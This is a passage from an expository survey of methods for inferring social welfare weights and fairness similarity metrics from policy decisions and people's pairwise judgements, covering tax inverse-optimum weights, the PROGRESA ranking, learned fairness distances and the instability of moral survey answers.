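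The EPA has since tried the second approach. In 2023, when it estimated the harm from greenhouse gases, it multiplied a fixed amount per year by remaining life expectancy. Kniesner and Viscusi calculate that this gives $24.8 million for a newborn and $2.8 million for someone aged 80. In January 2026 the agency stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone because it considered the estimates too uncertain. A comparison of dollar totals therefore gives zero weight to the deaths prevented, at every age. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, object that the agency still counts the costs to industry, which are also uncertain. In May the head of the agency said it was working on a new way to price these benefits (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Crafting New Way to Tally Health Benefit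 Costs, Zeldin Says*, 2026).

### Welfare weights implied by taxes

A tax system takes money from some people and gives it to others, so it also implies welfare weights. A welfare weight is how much a gain to a particular person or group counts, here an extra dollar for someone at a given income. Economists usually start with welfare weights and work out the best tax schedule. The inverse-optimum method runs the calculation backwards. *Tax-benefit revealed social preferences* (Bourguignon and Spadaro, 2012) starts from the distribution of income before and after redistribution and people's marginal tax rates, then solves for the weights that would make those rates optimal.

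The calculation depends on how people react to taxes. Suppose a government gives low earners one more dollar each. Some other people cut their working hours to qualify, and the total cost comes to $1.20 per dollar received. A tax cut for high earners leads some people to earn more and so pay more tax, and the net cost is only $0.70 per dollar received. A dollar of public money therefore buys 1/1.20 of a dollar for low earners or 1/0.70 for high earners. If the schedule is optimal, weight times marginal benefit must be equal for the two groups, as it was for the clinics:

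w_low / 1.20 = w_high / 0.70

The weight on low earners is then about 1.7 times the weight on high earners.

Hendren's *Measuring Economic Efficiency Using Inverse-Optimum Weights* (2020) finds that in the United States, gains to the poor should count about 1.5 to 2 times as much as gains to the rich. An earlier version, *Efficient Welfare Weights* (2017), shows that the shape of the income distribution alone bounds the weights, and that these bounds already favour the poor. The narrower range of 1.5 to 2 requires point estimates.

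Hendren uses these weights to measure economic efficiency, which doesn't require anyone in government to hold them. Making the tax system less progressive could turn $1 of gains to the poor into $1.50 to $2 of gains to the rich, and the weights are this rate of conversion. Reading them as the government's values requires the further assumption that the government knew the rate and was content with it.

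The inferred weights can change greatly with the assumed reaction to taxes. If a dollar for high earners costs only $0.40 in the example, low earners count three times as much as high earners. If high earners react so strongly that the tax cut brings in ten cents more than it costs, their weight becomes negative. The government could then make them better off and have more money for everyone else, so refusing the tax cut is optimal only if gains to high earners count as a loss. In a working-paper version of their study, Bourguignon and Spadaro found that the French system may imply negative weights on the richest taxpayers under some plausible assumptions about how labour supply responds.

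One improvement is to estimate the reactions instead of assuming them. *Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences in Europe and the US* (2014) uses the same data to estimate how labour supply responds and to infer the weights, for 17 European Union countries and the United States.

### The PROGRESA study

Mexico's PROGRESA programme, launched in 1997, paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month, then about $20, if they visited a doctor regularly or sent their children to school. Officials ranked households by a poverty score. In *What Do Policies Value?*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) ask whether some groups ranked higher because they gained more from the money or because the policy gave their gains more weight.

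The programme's randomised introduction makes it possible to estimate the gains separately. Of the 506 villages in the evaluation, officials randomly assigned 320 to start in 1998 and the other 186 to start in 2000. Björkegren and colleagues used surveys from the villages to estimate how the effects of the transfers varied with household characteristics. On average, transfers raised consumption by about 16% and reduced sick days among young children, but had almost no effect on missed school days. Indigenous households had larger gains in consumption than others.

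The researchers then looked for the weights that best explain the ranking of 7,767 households, each with at least one child under six and one aged 6 to 16. In their model, the value of giving the transfer to household i is

Sᵢ = ωᵢ × (β₁Δ₁ᵢ + β₂Δ₂ᵢ + β₃Δ₃ᵢ + α)

The three Δ terms are the predicted effects on log consumption, missed school days and sick days, and each β is the weight on the corresponding outcome. The constant α, set to 1, is the value of giving the transfer regardless of its measured effects. The welfare weight ωᵢ depends on the household's income and size, whether it is indigenous, and the age and schooling of its head. The researchers fit this model much as they would fit one to survey answers. They treat the ranking as a series of choices, in which the top household is chosen from the whole list, the next from those remaining, and so on.

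The β weights cannot be identified if every characteristic that affects a household's gains could also affect its welfare weight, because the welfare weights alone could then explain any ranking. Björkegren and colleagues therefore assume that some characteristics, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34 in the household, affect how much it gains but not how much its gains count. Two households can then have the same welfare weight but different expected gains, and the weight on those gains can be estimated from which household ranks higher.

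| Characteristic | Weight if effects are ignored | Weight once effects are included |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 0.606 | −0.174 |
| Income (logarithm) | −0.237 | −0.190 |
| Each additional member | 0.116 | 0.104 |
| Each year of the head's age | −0.020 | −0.016 |
| Head finished middle school | −1.007 | −0.727 |

The figures are logarithms, so 0 means no special treatment. If effects are ignored, indigenous households seem to have 1.83 times the weight of otherwise similar households. Including their larger gains lowers the figure to 0.84. The weight also falls by about half if the head of the household finished middle school.

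The weight on the logarithm of consumption is 6.07, so a group with a lower welfare weight can still rank higher if its consumption gain is large enough. Leaving out health and schooling, a household with the average consumption gain of 0.149 has a value of 6.07 × 0.149 + 1 = 1.90. An indigenous household with a gain of 0.30 and a welfare weight of 0.84 has a value of 0.84 × (6.07 × 0.30 + 1) = 2.37, so it ranks higher.

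The β on consumption, 6.07, measures only how much more weight the ranking puts on spending than the families themselves do. Families decide for themselves how much of the transfer to spend, and α already covers the benefit of having more money to use as they like. Björkegren and colleagues call this extra weight paternalism, and they firmly reject the hypothesis of no paternalism. The weights on schooling and health are much less precise.

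The negative weight on indigenous households is also less certain than it appears in the table, because it becomes positive when the researchers measure consumption in pesos instead of logarithms, or use only the yes-or-no eligibility decision instead of the full ranking. In both cases it is still smaller, relative to the other weights, than the ranking alone would suggest. The evidence that larger gains explain much of these households' priority is therefore stronger than the evidence that the programme put them at a disadvantage.

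The researchers compared these weights with two others. A revised poverty score from 2003 implied a slightly positive weight on indigenous households, 0.062. In a 2023 survey of 429 Mexican residents, the median answers gave 0.065. The researchers also calculated how households would have ranked if they all had the same welfare weight. This ranking would have given indigenous households much higher priority than the real one did, and would no longer have favoured households whose heads had little schooling.

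### Mistaken beliefs and other causes of a choice

All of these methods assume that the decision-maker knew what the options would do. Suppose officials have one grant to give to either a northern or a southern village, and value gains in both equally. They believe the grant would raise incomes by 30 pesos a head in the north and 20 in the south, so they choose the north. A trial later finds gains of 15 in the north and 30 in the south. An analyst who uses the trial results will wrongly conclude that the officials count a northern peso at least twice as much as a southern one, when they were only mistaken about the effects.

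The same thing happens when officials divide a budget smoothly. They set weight times *believed* marginal benefit equal across groups, while the analyst uses the actual marginal benefit. It follows that

implied weight = true weight × (believed benefit / actual benefit)

for each group, up to a common scale. If officials overestimate one group's gains by half and judge the other's correctly, the first group's implied weight is 50% too high relative to the other's. More data on their decisions would not help, because the decisions depend only on the product of the true weight and the believed benefit. Separating the two takes independent evidence of what the officials believed.

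This matters for PROGRESA, because officials designed the original ranking before the trial had produced results. If they thought everyone would gain equally, the middle column of the table is the better guide to their values, and they strongly favoured indigenous households. The right-hand column assumes that officials already knew what the trial would find. The French result has a similar alternative explanation. Legislators who set high taxes on the rich may have wanted the revenue and underestimated how much less the rich would work, without wishing them harm.

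Political bargaining can produce weights that nobody holds. Suppose half the members of the health authority care only about rural lives and the other half only about urban lives, and they compromise on the budget described earlier. The analyst will still infer that a rural life is worth two urban ones. Björkegren and colleagues say their method can be applied to allocations reached by deliberation, without a single policymaker. In such cases, the weights describe the group's compromise rather than any member's moral view.

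Administrative limits have similar effects. PROGRESA's officials could not reliably observe how poor each household was, so they classified households by income per head and then used a statistical procedure to predict that classification from other characteristics. Schooling may have lowered a household's rank because it helped to predict income, not because anyone thought that educated people's gains mattered less. Similarly, if a remote household costs twice as much to reach, officials who value everyone equally may leave it out, and an analyst who assumes equal costs will wrongly infer that they gave it a low weight.

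Prejudice is different, because a low weight on a group that officials despise may correctly describe the officials' values. That gives nobody else a reason to adopt the weight, and a system trained on such decisions can reproduce the prejudice. Björkegren and colleagues point out that if a policy is racially biased and the analyst leaves race out of the model, the estimates may show the bias as a preference about income.

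Their reply to the problem of beliefs is that officials who see the implied weights can correct the policy. Since the effects are estimated from a randomised trial rather than from the allocation itself, people can dispute them separately from the values. Officials who reject the weight of 0.84 for indigenous households can challenge the estimated gains, or accept those gains and change the ranking. In *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight call this kind of analysis a value audit and suggest that outside groups could conduct one without the government's permission. For example, a local charity might audit a proposed vaccine distribution plan and take the results to a public hearing.

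On this reading, the weights are the values that someone who accepts the estimated effects would need to defend the allocation, whether or not its designers had them in mind. The reply is strongest where there is a good trial, as in Mexico. Most tax schedules have never been tested in a trial, so a government that dislikes its implied weights can always dispute the assumption about how high earners react to taxes.

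## Learning which people or cases count as alike

Scoring functions help decide whose claim is stronger, while a distance helps apply the principle, which goes back to Aristotle, that like cases should be treated alike. This principle gives no guidance until someone specifies which cases are alike. For example, a hospital that ranks kidney patients only by waiting time and one that ignores waiting time can both claim to follow it.

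Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned the maxim into a mathematical condition, known as individual fairness. Suppose a lender approves applicant x with probability p(x), and d(x, y) is the distance between two applicants in the respects that matter for a loan, on a scale from 0 to 1. The lender is fair if, for every pair of applicants,

|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

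If two applicants are 0.1 apart and the lender approves one with probability 0.7, it must approve the other with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8. The rule uses probabilities so that the odds of approval can change gradually between similar applicants. A lender with a fixed cut-off approves one applicant for certain and rejects another who barely differs, which is a gap of 1 in treatment.

The condition leaves the lender a lot of freedom. Giving everyone the same odds always satisfies it, and Dwork and colleagues let the lender choose, from all the rules that meet the condition, the one that best serves its own aims. Two companies could use the same distance even if one wants customers with poor credit and the other wants customers with good credit. But the moral content comes entirely from the distance, since the lender must treat everyone identically if d is 0 for every pair and may do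 as it likes if d is 1 for every pair.

Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator or a civil rights organisation to propose the distance, and wanted it to be public and open to revision. They also noted that someone might adjust it deliberately, for example to reflect a view of affirmative action on which the usual measures fail to capture potential left undeveloped by unequal access to resources. On that view, the strongest applicants from a disadvantaged group should count as close to the strongest applicants from elsewhere. Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, still knew of no widely accepted distance for most tasks. They and others have tried to estimate one instead.

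### The conditions on a distance

A distance has to meet three conditions:

- It is never negative, and everyone is at distance 0 from themselves.
- It is symmetric, so d(x, y) = d(y, x).
- It obeys the triangle inequality, d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), so a detour through a third person is never a short cut.

Mathematicians usually also require that only identical items be at distance 0. Halpern uses the standard name "pseudometric" for a distance function without this requirement. Moral distances normally have to be pseudometrics, since two patients who differ only in hair colour should be at distance 0.

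Dwork and colleagues do not require the triangle inequality, but their fairness condition in effect enforces it. Suppose a panel puts loan applicants A and B 0.1 apart, B and C 0.1 apart, and A and C 0.5 apart. Under the condition, A's and B's probabilities of getting a loan can differ by at most 0.1, and so can B's and C's. A's and C's can therefore differ by at most 0.2, so the panel's figure of 0.5 has no effect.

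### The weighted form and its matrix

Most attempts to learn a distance use this form, which statisticians call a Mahalanobis distance:

d(x, y)² = (x − y)ᵀ M (x − y)

Here x and y are lists of feature values and M is a matrix, a square table of weights with one row and one column per feature. With two features, and gaps of v₁ and v₂ between two people, it becomes

d² = m₁₁v₁² + m₂₂v₂² + 2m₁₂v₁v₂

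The diagonal entries m₁₁ and m₂₂ are weights on the squared gaps. The off-diagonal entry m₁₂ determines whether gaps in the two features add to each other or cancel out.

Suppose the features are income and debt, both in units of $10,000, and both diagonal entries are 1. Applicant A earns 5 and owes 2, B earns 7 and owes 4, and C earns 4 and owes 3. If the off-diagonal entry is 0, the squared distance from A is 8 for B and 2 for C, so A is more like C. If the off-diagonal entry is −0.8, the squared distance from A is 1.6 for B and 3.6 for C, so A is more like B. The negative entry encodes the view that B's extra income and extra debt roughly offset each other, while C is worse off than A on both counts. Diagonal weights alone cannot encode that view.

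M has to be symmetric because only the sum of m₁₂ and m₂₁ affects the distance. No data could separate the two, so researchers set them equal. M also has to be positive semidefinite, which means that vᵀMv is never negative, whatever the gaps v. Otherwise some pairs would have a negative squared distance. If estimation moved the off-diagonal entry to −1.2, the squared distance between A and B would be 8 − 9.6 = −1.6.

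One remedy is to set any negative eigenvalue of M to zero. The eigenvalues are the weights M puts on certain perpendicular directions. With an off-diagonal entry of −1.2, the weight is −0.2 on the direction in which income and debt rise together and 2.2 on the direction in which one rises as the other falls. Changing −0.2 to zero gives the nearest permissible matrix, with 1.1 on the diagonal and −1.1 off it. Under the corrected matrix, A and B are at distance 0. Mukherjee and colleagues make this correction after every step of their estimation.

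The alternative is to write M as LᵀL and estimate L. The squared distance is then the squared length of L(x − y), which cannot be negative. L converts the features into new coordinates in which d is ordinary straight-line distance, so the triangle inequality also holds. Giving L only a few rows reduces the number of unknowns. With 20 features, M has 210 separate entries, but only 57 degrees of freedom if L has three rows. However, a search for the best L can stall or end at a wrong answer. In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026) first compute a rough estimate, and prove that a step-by-step search from there converges quickly to the true matrix.

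### Questions that people can answer

Few people can give consistent numbers for how far apart two individuals are, which makes it hard to estimate M directly from such ratings. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) calls the task difficult, if not impossible, even for experts. It uses only people's judgements of which individuals are equally deserving, and links those individuals in a graph.

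Mukherjee and colleagues fit M to yes-or-no answers about whether two individuals are comparable, that is, whether they differ only in ways irrelevant to the task. In their model, the probability of a yes is 2 / (1 + exp(d²)), which is 1 when the distance d is 0. With the off-diagonal entry of −0.8, a respondent would call A and B comparable about 34% of the time, and A and C about 5%.

Triplet questions ask whether A is more like B or more like C. Olson and colleagues model the answers with the Bradley-Terry formula, using squared distances in place of scores:

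P(A is more like B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d²(A, C) − d²(A, B))))

For the three applicants this gives 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or 88%. In simulations with a known matrix, the researchers trained classifiers to be fair by the estimated distance, and their measure of fairness was within 1% of its value under the true distance. But they generated answers for half of all possible triplets, which for 120 individuals is about 840,000, far more than a human panel could give.

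Triplet answers also don't determine the overall scale of the distance, just as choices between patients don't determine the overall size of the weights. Ranking patients doesn't require that size, but individual fairness does require a scale, because doubling every distance doubles the permitted gap in treatment. The scale therefore has to be set using something other than triplet answers.

Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, learns the metric from a few exact answers. Her procedure relies on an arbiter, a fair-minded person who knows the field. The procedure picks one individual as a reference point and uses triplet questions to sort everyone else by distance from that person. The arbiter then states the exact distances for the first and last people in this order. If the two distances are close, everyone in between gets roughly the same value. If not, the procedure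 splits the list in half and repeats the step. The number of exact answers needed grows much more slowly than the number of people.

The estimated distance between two people is the difference between their distances from the reference point. By the triangle inequality, this estimate exceeds the true distance by at most a small rounding error. Underestimates are safe in that they only make the fairness condition stricter, but they can be large. Two people who are both 0.4 from the reference point get an estimate of 0, even though they could be up to 0.8 apart. Ilvento therefore repeats the procedure with several reference points and keeps the largest estimate for each pair.

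Her method doesn't require the distance to have the matrix form, but it assumes that the arbiter has no explicit biases, never changes her mind and answers consistently, and that multiple arbiters all agree. A relaxed version lets the arbiter make small errors in the exact distances and call some comparisons too close to decide. The people in the kidney surveys who reversed their judgement of the same pair would still not qualify as arbiters.

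### Constraints without a distance

Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, ask people to compare pairs of individuals without using a distance. They offer four answers: a fair system must treat the two the same, must treat the first at least as well as the second, must treat the second at least as well as the first, or may treat them differently. A distance cannot express the second and third answers, because it is symmetric.

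An algorithm then looks for the most accurate classifier that keeps violations of these answers below a limit. Suppose a respondent holds that B should do at least as well as A, but the classifier gives A a good outcome 80% of the time and B only 50%. The gap is 30 percentage points, so if 10 are permitted, the excess is 20. The algorithm limits the average excess, giving more weight to constraints that more people endorse.

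Jung and colleagues collected such answers from 43 people about defendants in the records of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The respondents differed widely in what they considered fair and in how much their demands conflicted with accurate prediction. Most of the conflict came from a small fraction of the constraints.

*Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) notes that no method based on a sample of pairs can guarantee individual fairness across a whole population. Jung and colleagues instead prove a guarantee about the average violation among new people. A learned matrix gives a distance for every new pair, but only because the researcher assumes that the formula fits people outside the sample.

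### Directions with zero length

A different approach is to take groups whose members ought to count as alike and learn which differences to ignore. Mukherjee and colleagues applied it to word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. They used 1,200 popular baby names from New York City, because they held that software for tasks such as screening résumés should treat all names alike. They found the directions along which the names varied most, and chose M so that differences in those directions add nothing to the distance. In the two-feature example, if comparable applicants differed only by equal amounts of income and debt, the method would put 0.5 on the diagonal of M and −0.5 off it, and the distance between A and B would be 0.

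Under ordinary distance, European-American names were closer to pleasant words than African-American names were, with an effect size of 1.36 in one test. Removing 50 directions reduced the effect to 0.33, which was no longer statistically significant. The method eliminated five of seven unwanted associations, including some that did not involve names, but not the association between mathematics and male terms. It kept harmless associations, such as the one between flowers and pleasant words.

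The method depends on the members of each group being alike, because it can erase any relevant differences between them. Likeness is easier to judge for names than for people. For a task that predicts whether someone earns over $50,000, Mukherjee and colleagues had no human judgements of likeness. They used their yes-or-no model instead, and counted a man and a woman as comparable if both earned over $50,000 or both earned less. This makes recorded income the standard of likeness, so if employers underpay women, an underpaid woman will count as similar to less qualified men.

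### What human judges have produced

Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, recruited 29 Americans who had served on a jury and kept the answers of the 20 who passed their quality checks. Each participant used a five-point scale to rate how likely each of 200 defendants was to reoffend within two years. The researchers assumed that defendants with similar ratings were similar. They fitted three kinds of distance to 140 defendants, tested them on the other 60, and repeated this ten times with different splits.

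The learned distances were much better than unweighted distance at predicting which of two defendants had a rating closer to a third defendant's, but only slightly better at predicting a defendant's rating from the ratings of the five nearest defendants. The researchers also fitted one kind of distance to the COMPAS tool's own risk scores. It got 38% of triplets wrong, against 40% for unweighted distance. This two-point gain was smaller than the variation between splits, which was about four points.

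These distances measure perceived risk, not likeness in the respects that matter morally. Two defendants can seem equally likely to reoffend even if one would steal and the other would kill. Similar perceptions of risk also did not lead to similar decisions. One respondent granted bail to 76.5% of the defendants they rated extremely likely to reoffend, while at least one other granted it to none of theirs.

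Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, asked annotators directly about the similarity of defendants in the COMPAS data. Ten annotators judged 500 pairs for each of two populations, African-American and white defendants, from profiles that left out race. Agreement was 0.55 for one population and 0.51 for the other, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Shah fitted a separate matrix to the majority judgements for each population.

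To set the scale, Shah then asked 30 Black and 30 white respondents how far apart the risk scores of similar defendants could acceptably be. Each judged 200 pairs that were similar by the fitted distance. The gap that a respondent would accept half the time had a median of 0.039 in the Black panel and 0.063 in the white panel, on scores from 0 to 1. The evidence does not establish that the panels differ, because another way of summarising the answers gave a difference whose margin of error included zero.

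Shah used these tolerances to train a predictor, with a distance based on partly different features from those the annotators saw. Violations fell from 22% of the tested pairs under a looser tolerance of 0.10 to 3%, and accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.2%. But simply shrinking every score to a tenth of its original distance from 0.5 removed all observed violations and left accuracy at 68.1%, because every defendant stayed on the same side of the 0.5 cut-off. Defendants who had scored 0.45 and 0.55 would now score 0.495 and 0.505, and a court that applied the cut-off would still treat them in opposite ways. The scores would also give almost no information about how risky anyone was. A fairness condition on scores therefore protects people only if the final decision also varies gradually with the score.

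Communities with different standards create a further difficulty. In an example of Shah's, four people have scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. One standard requires the first two people to be within 1/6 of each other, and likewise the last two. Another requires this only of the middle two. Either standard alone can be met by moving scores by 1/12, but meeting both requires moving some scores by 1/4, because together the constraints link all four people in a chain. Shah proves that with n people, satisfying several standards at once can require up to n − 1 times as much change as satisfying the most demanding one alone.

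### Moral similarity between cases

The philosopher Martin Peterson applies the same maxim to moral problems instead of people. His book *The Ethics of Technology* (2017) proposes five principles for judging technologies: cost-benefit, precaution, sustainability, autonomy and fairness. Each principle has paradigm cases, to which it clearly applies. One decides a new case by rating how similar it is to the paradigm cases and applying the principle that governs the most similar paradigm case.

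Peterson uses multidimensional scaling to turn the ratings into a map, placing the cases so that the distances between them match the ratings as closely as possible. Fitting a matrix M requires choosing the features beforehand, but scaling needs only the ratings, and the researcher interprets the resulting dimensions afterwards.

In a test of whether people share such a map, 475 engineering students at Texas A&M University read ten short cases, two for each principle, and rated the moral similarity of all 45 pairs on a seven-point scale. Of these students, 392 gave usable answers. One group chose a principle for each case before rating similarity, and the other did so afterwards. In a three-dimensional map of the average ratings, the two cases for each principle lay close together in both groups. In two dimensions, the autonomy and fairness cases were not clearly separated.

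The average ratings had a reliability of 0.99, but individual students agreed only weakly. The correlation between two students' ratings averaged 0.29 in one group and 0.23 in the other. Averaging over about 200 people produces a reliability of nearly 0.99 even with correlations that low. Only 9% of students matched all ten cases to the intended principles. When the analysis kept just one case per principle, most of the maps fitted no better than maps of shuffled ratings. The students therefore shared a sense of which cases belonged together, but the data give little support for the longer distances between principles.

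Shrader-Frechette, in a review of *The Ethics of Technology*, objects that moral similarity has no definite meaning until someone specifies how the cases are similar. One person may compare two cases by how catastrophic the outcome could be and another by how fairly the risks fall, so averaging their ratings would mix answers to different questions. Choosing the basis for comparison is a moral judgement, so the ratings already contain some of the moral judgement that the method is supposed to provide. Shrader-Frechette adds that the case descriptions influence the answers. The case about greenhouse gases covered only sustainability, and most respondents unsurprisingly chose the sustainability principle.

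The test partly answers this objection, because the paired cases clustered even among students who had not yet seen the five principles. They would not have clustered if everyone had used an unrelated standard. The test does not answer the complaint about the descriptions, since both groups read the same ones.

Defenders of the method accept that ratings alone do not establish what anyone ought to do. They add the premise that people's judgements of similarity are reasonably accurate on average, much as Ilvento assumes a fair-minded arbiter. Someone who rejects the premise can still use the ratings to check for consistency. A person who rates two cases as nearly identical but applies the cost-benefit principle to one and the precautionary principle to the other has reason to revise the rating or one of the verdicts.

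## What forced choices leave out

Researchers who estimate weights from pairwise comparisons assume that people have such weights. They also assume that people would give much the same answers next week, reach those answers by something like adding up features, prefer one of the two options, and can judge a case without knowing how the rule treats other cases. There is evidence against each of these assumptions, though some failures distort the estimates much more than others.

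### Answers that change

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people the same questions about kidney patients repeatedly over two weeks. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and asked each person to complete ten sessions of 60 choices. Six pairs of patients came up in every session. The order of the patients and their features varied, so that participants would be less likely to recognise the repeated pairs. The analysis covers the people who answered at least 300 questions, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

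The researchers measured stability as the share of a person's answers that went to the patient they chose more often, so it cannot fall below 50%. It was about 99% for pairs on which almost everyone agreed. For the four pairs that divided participants most, it averaged between 86% and 90%, so people departed from their usual answer 10% to 14% of the time (the paper's abstract gives 10% to 18%). Two answers from the same person conflict more often than that, because someone who picks patient A 86% of the time has a 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or 24%, chance of answering differently on two occasions. Only five of the 52 people in the second study never changed an answer to a repeated pair.

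The closeness of the choices seems to explain the unstable answers better than carelessness does. When Boerstler and colleagues fitted weights to each person's answers, they found that stability on the divisive pairs rose with the gap between the two patients' scores, with a correlation of 0.54. People also seem to have answered with care. In the second study, they took longer over their unusual answers, averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1 for one pair. They also had to confirm every choice, and went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

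Random-utility models predict this pattern. In the logistic model, a patient whose score is 1.8 higher than the other's has an 86% chance of being chosen, and one whose score is 4.6 higher has a 99% chance. If people's weights are fixed, enough answers will still yield the right exchange rates.

A person's weights may change from day to day. Suppose that on some days someone treats a dependant as worth three years of waiting, and on other days as worth seven. Their choice between a patient with one more dependant and a patient who has waited five years longer will depend on the day. A survey on one day could produce a confident estimate of three or seven, while a survey spread over many days could produce an estimate near five, which is not their view on any day.

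To look for such changes, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, and models of different people on about 74%. Models of the same person disagreed partly because 60 answers are too few to fit a model precisely. When the researchers generated answers from a fixed rule, models from different sessions agreed on about 88% of pairs. They take the difference between 88% and 80% as evidence that people change how they decide. However, the fixed rule made no errors, so a person with constant weights and some random error could also produce such a difference.

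Close calls reveal the most about a person's exchange rates, but people's answers to them are also the least stable. Predicting choices is easier than estimating weights. Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, correctly predicted 86% to 92% of choices in data from repeated kidney surveys, but a model can predict the many lopsided choices correctly and still estimate the exchange rates poorly. Boerstler and colleagues accept that asking once may be enough when little is at stake or the answer is clear, but they argue that policies on decisions as serious as kidney allocation should not rest on surveys that never test whether answers change.

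### Rules of thumb

The interviews by Keswani and colleagues suggest that many people do not add up weighted features the way the models assume. Ten of the twenty interviewees applied thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature before using it. Some counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewer had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. One interviewee dismissed a two-year difference in waiting time as too small to matter and decided by years of life gained. Eight people gave a single feature as their reason in a difficult case, often after ruling out the others.

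Four people counted points for each patient. One gave a patient three points for having more dependants, more years to gain and a normal weight, and gave the other patient two for longer working hours and a longer wait.

If a researcher fits a weighted sum to forced choices, the exchange rate between two features can depend on the survey. Suppose someone gives a patient one point for having more dependants and one for having more years of life to gain, however large the difference. This person has no exchange rate between dependants and years. But if the patients in a survey always differ by one dependant and five years, the fitted weights will make a dependant worth five years, and if they always differ by one dependant and twenty years, the same person will seem to think a dependant is worth twenty.

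One reply is that a weighted sum can still be a good approximation for cases like those in the survey, and many interviewees said that weighing features came closest to how they decided. Modellers can also build thresholds and counting into the scoring function.

Another reply is that a metric need not copy people's shortcuts. Someone who ignores a two-year difference in waiting because six features are too many to keep in mind may not want a computer to ignore it. By contrast, one interviewee treated dependants as a yes-or-no matter because the suffering is enormous whether one child or two lose a parent. That is a moral view, and a metric meant to represent this person should include it. Choices alone do not show which departures from a weighted sum are views and which are shortcuts. Asking people for their reasons helps, but it can also change their answers. Four interviewees revised an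 opinion while explaining it, including one who had said that a patient's working hours should not matter and then used them as a sign of quality of life.

### Equal treatment and indecision

Someone who thinks a self-driving car should ignore sex still has to choose between a man and a woman if the survey offers only those two answers. Bigman and Gray tested how much this matters with about 2,350 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned some to say which of two groups a car should kill to save the other. The rest could also answer that the car should treat both groups equally. Of the people forced to choose, 87.7% saved women over men, but 97.9% of those offered the third answer chose equal treatment. Equal treatment was their most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

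In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, the Moral Machine researchers Awad, Dsouza and colleagues object to the wording because the first two options mention killing and the third does not. An equally accurate third option would be that the car should "indiscriminately kill" members of both groups, which sounds much worse.

Bigman and Gray's second study, with 843 Americans, partly answers this. Its third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Support for equal treatment remained high, at 92.6% for sex, 88.8% for fitness and 84.7% for social status. But 53.1% now preferred to spare people obeying the law over people breaking it. Awad and colleagues point out that the new wording reduced support for equal treatment by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

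They also argue that visitors to the Moral Machine who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it themselves and based their choices on something else, such as whether the car had to swerve. If millions had done so, the estimated effect of age would have been close to zero. This is true, but it would also be close to zero if half the visitors favoured the young and half the old.

Their best evidence comes from a part of the website that let visitors state their preferences directly. After the dilemmas, 585,531 people adjusted sliders for the nine factors, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Preferences for saving humans, more lives, the young and law-abiding pedestrians remained strong. The most common position for sex, fitness and social status was the midpoint, although choices in the dilemmas had favoured people of high status. Each slider started at an estimate based on the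 visitor's choices, which may have kept some answers close to those choices.

Equal treatment is therefore the most common preference for sex, fitness and social status under both methods, but the results differ for age. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted equal treatment of children and elderly people in the first study, while most Moral Machine visitors moved the slider to the side of the young or left it there.

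Other people may be unable to decide, and so want neither option nor equal treatment. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) searched the transcripts of the kidney interviews for signs of indecision, such as hedging, going back and forth, or discomfort with having to choose. They found at least one sign in 18 of the 20 interviews, and in eight interviews they found signs in two or more of the three comparisons. But these comparisons were harder than most, because Keswani and colleagues had built one around features that the interviewee considered important and had taken the other two from pairs known to produce unstable answers. Flanigan and Si also cite kidney experiments in which participants often reported indecision when the survey let them.

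Adding up the considerations for each option separately distinguishes two kinds of indecision, conflict and indifference. If the considerations total 0.45 for patient A and 0.40 for patient B, the person sees strong reasons for both and is conflicted. If they total 0.05 and 0.04, the person sees little reason to choose either and is indifferent. A standard random-utility model uses only the differences, 0.05 and 0.01, so it treats both cases as near ties.

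Flanigan and Si then simulated 40 people with known weights on five features. When undecided, the simulated people tossed a coin, followed their most important feature, or picked the candidate most like themselves. A learning algorithm designed for ordinary random error misestimated their weights by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. The resulting rules still led to good decisions on average, with a loss of at most 2.6% of the difference in value between the best and worst candidates. In the worst single case, the loss was between 17% and 39% of the largest such difference.

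Letting the simulated people report indecision usually made learning faster, since being undecided shows that the options are nearly balanced. In one setting, the error in the weights after 100 questions, on a scale from 0 to 2, was 0.014 when people could report indecision and 0.16 with forced answers, even when the algorithm had the right model of how people erred. Discarding the questions that people could not decide raised the error to 0.34. Forced answers did better only in the setting with the most indecision. These gains come entirely from simulations in which people reported indecision accurately. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might use the option to avoid the effort of deciding.

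### Priorities about the whole rule

Someone asked whether a kidney should go to patient a or patient b might reasonably want to know who received the last one. Flanigan and Si account for this by letting people evaluate whole rules, each of which specifies a decision for every case that could arise. A person can have several weighted priorities, each of which assigns every rule F a value u(F). One priority might be to save as many people as possible. Another, which Flanigan and Si call egalitarianism, might be to ensure that nobody receives too little over time.

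To find out what a priority implies for one case, take a rule, keep its decisions in all other cases, and change only the decision in this one:

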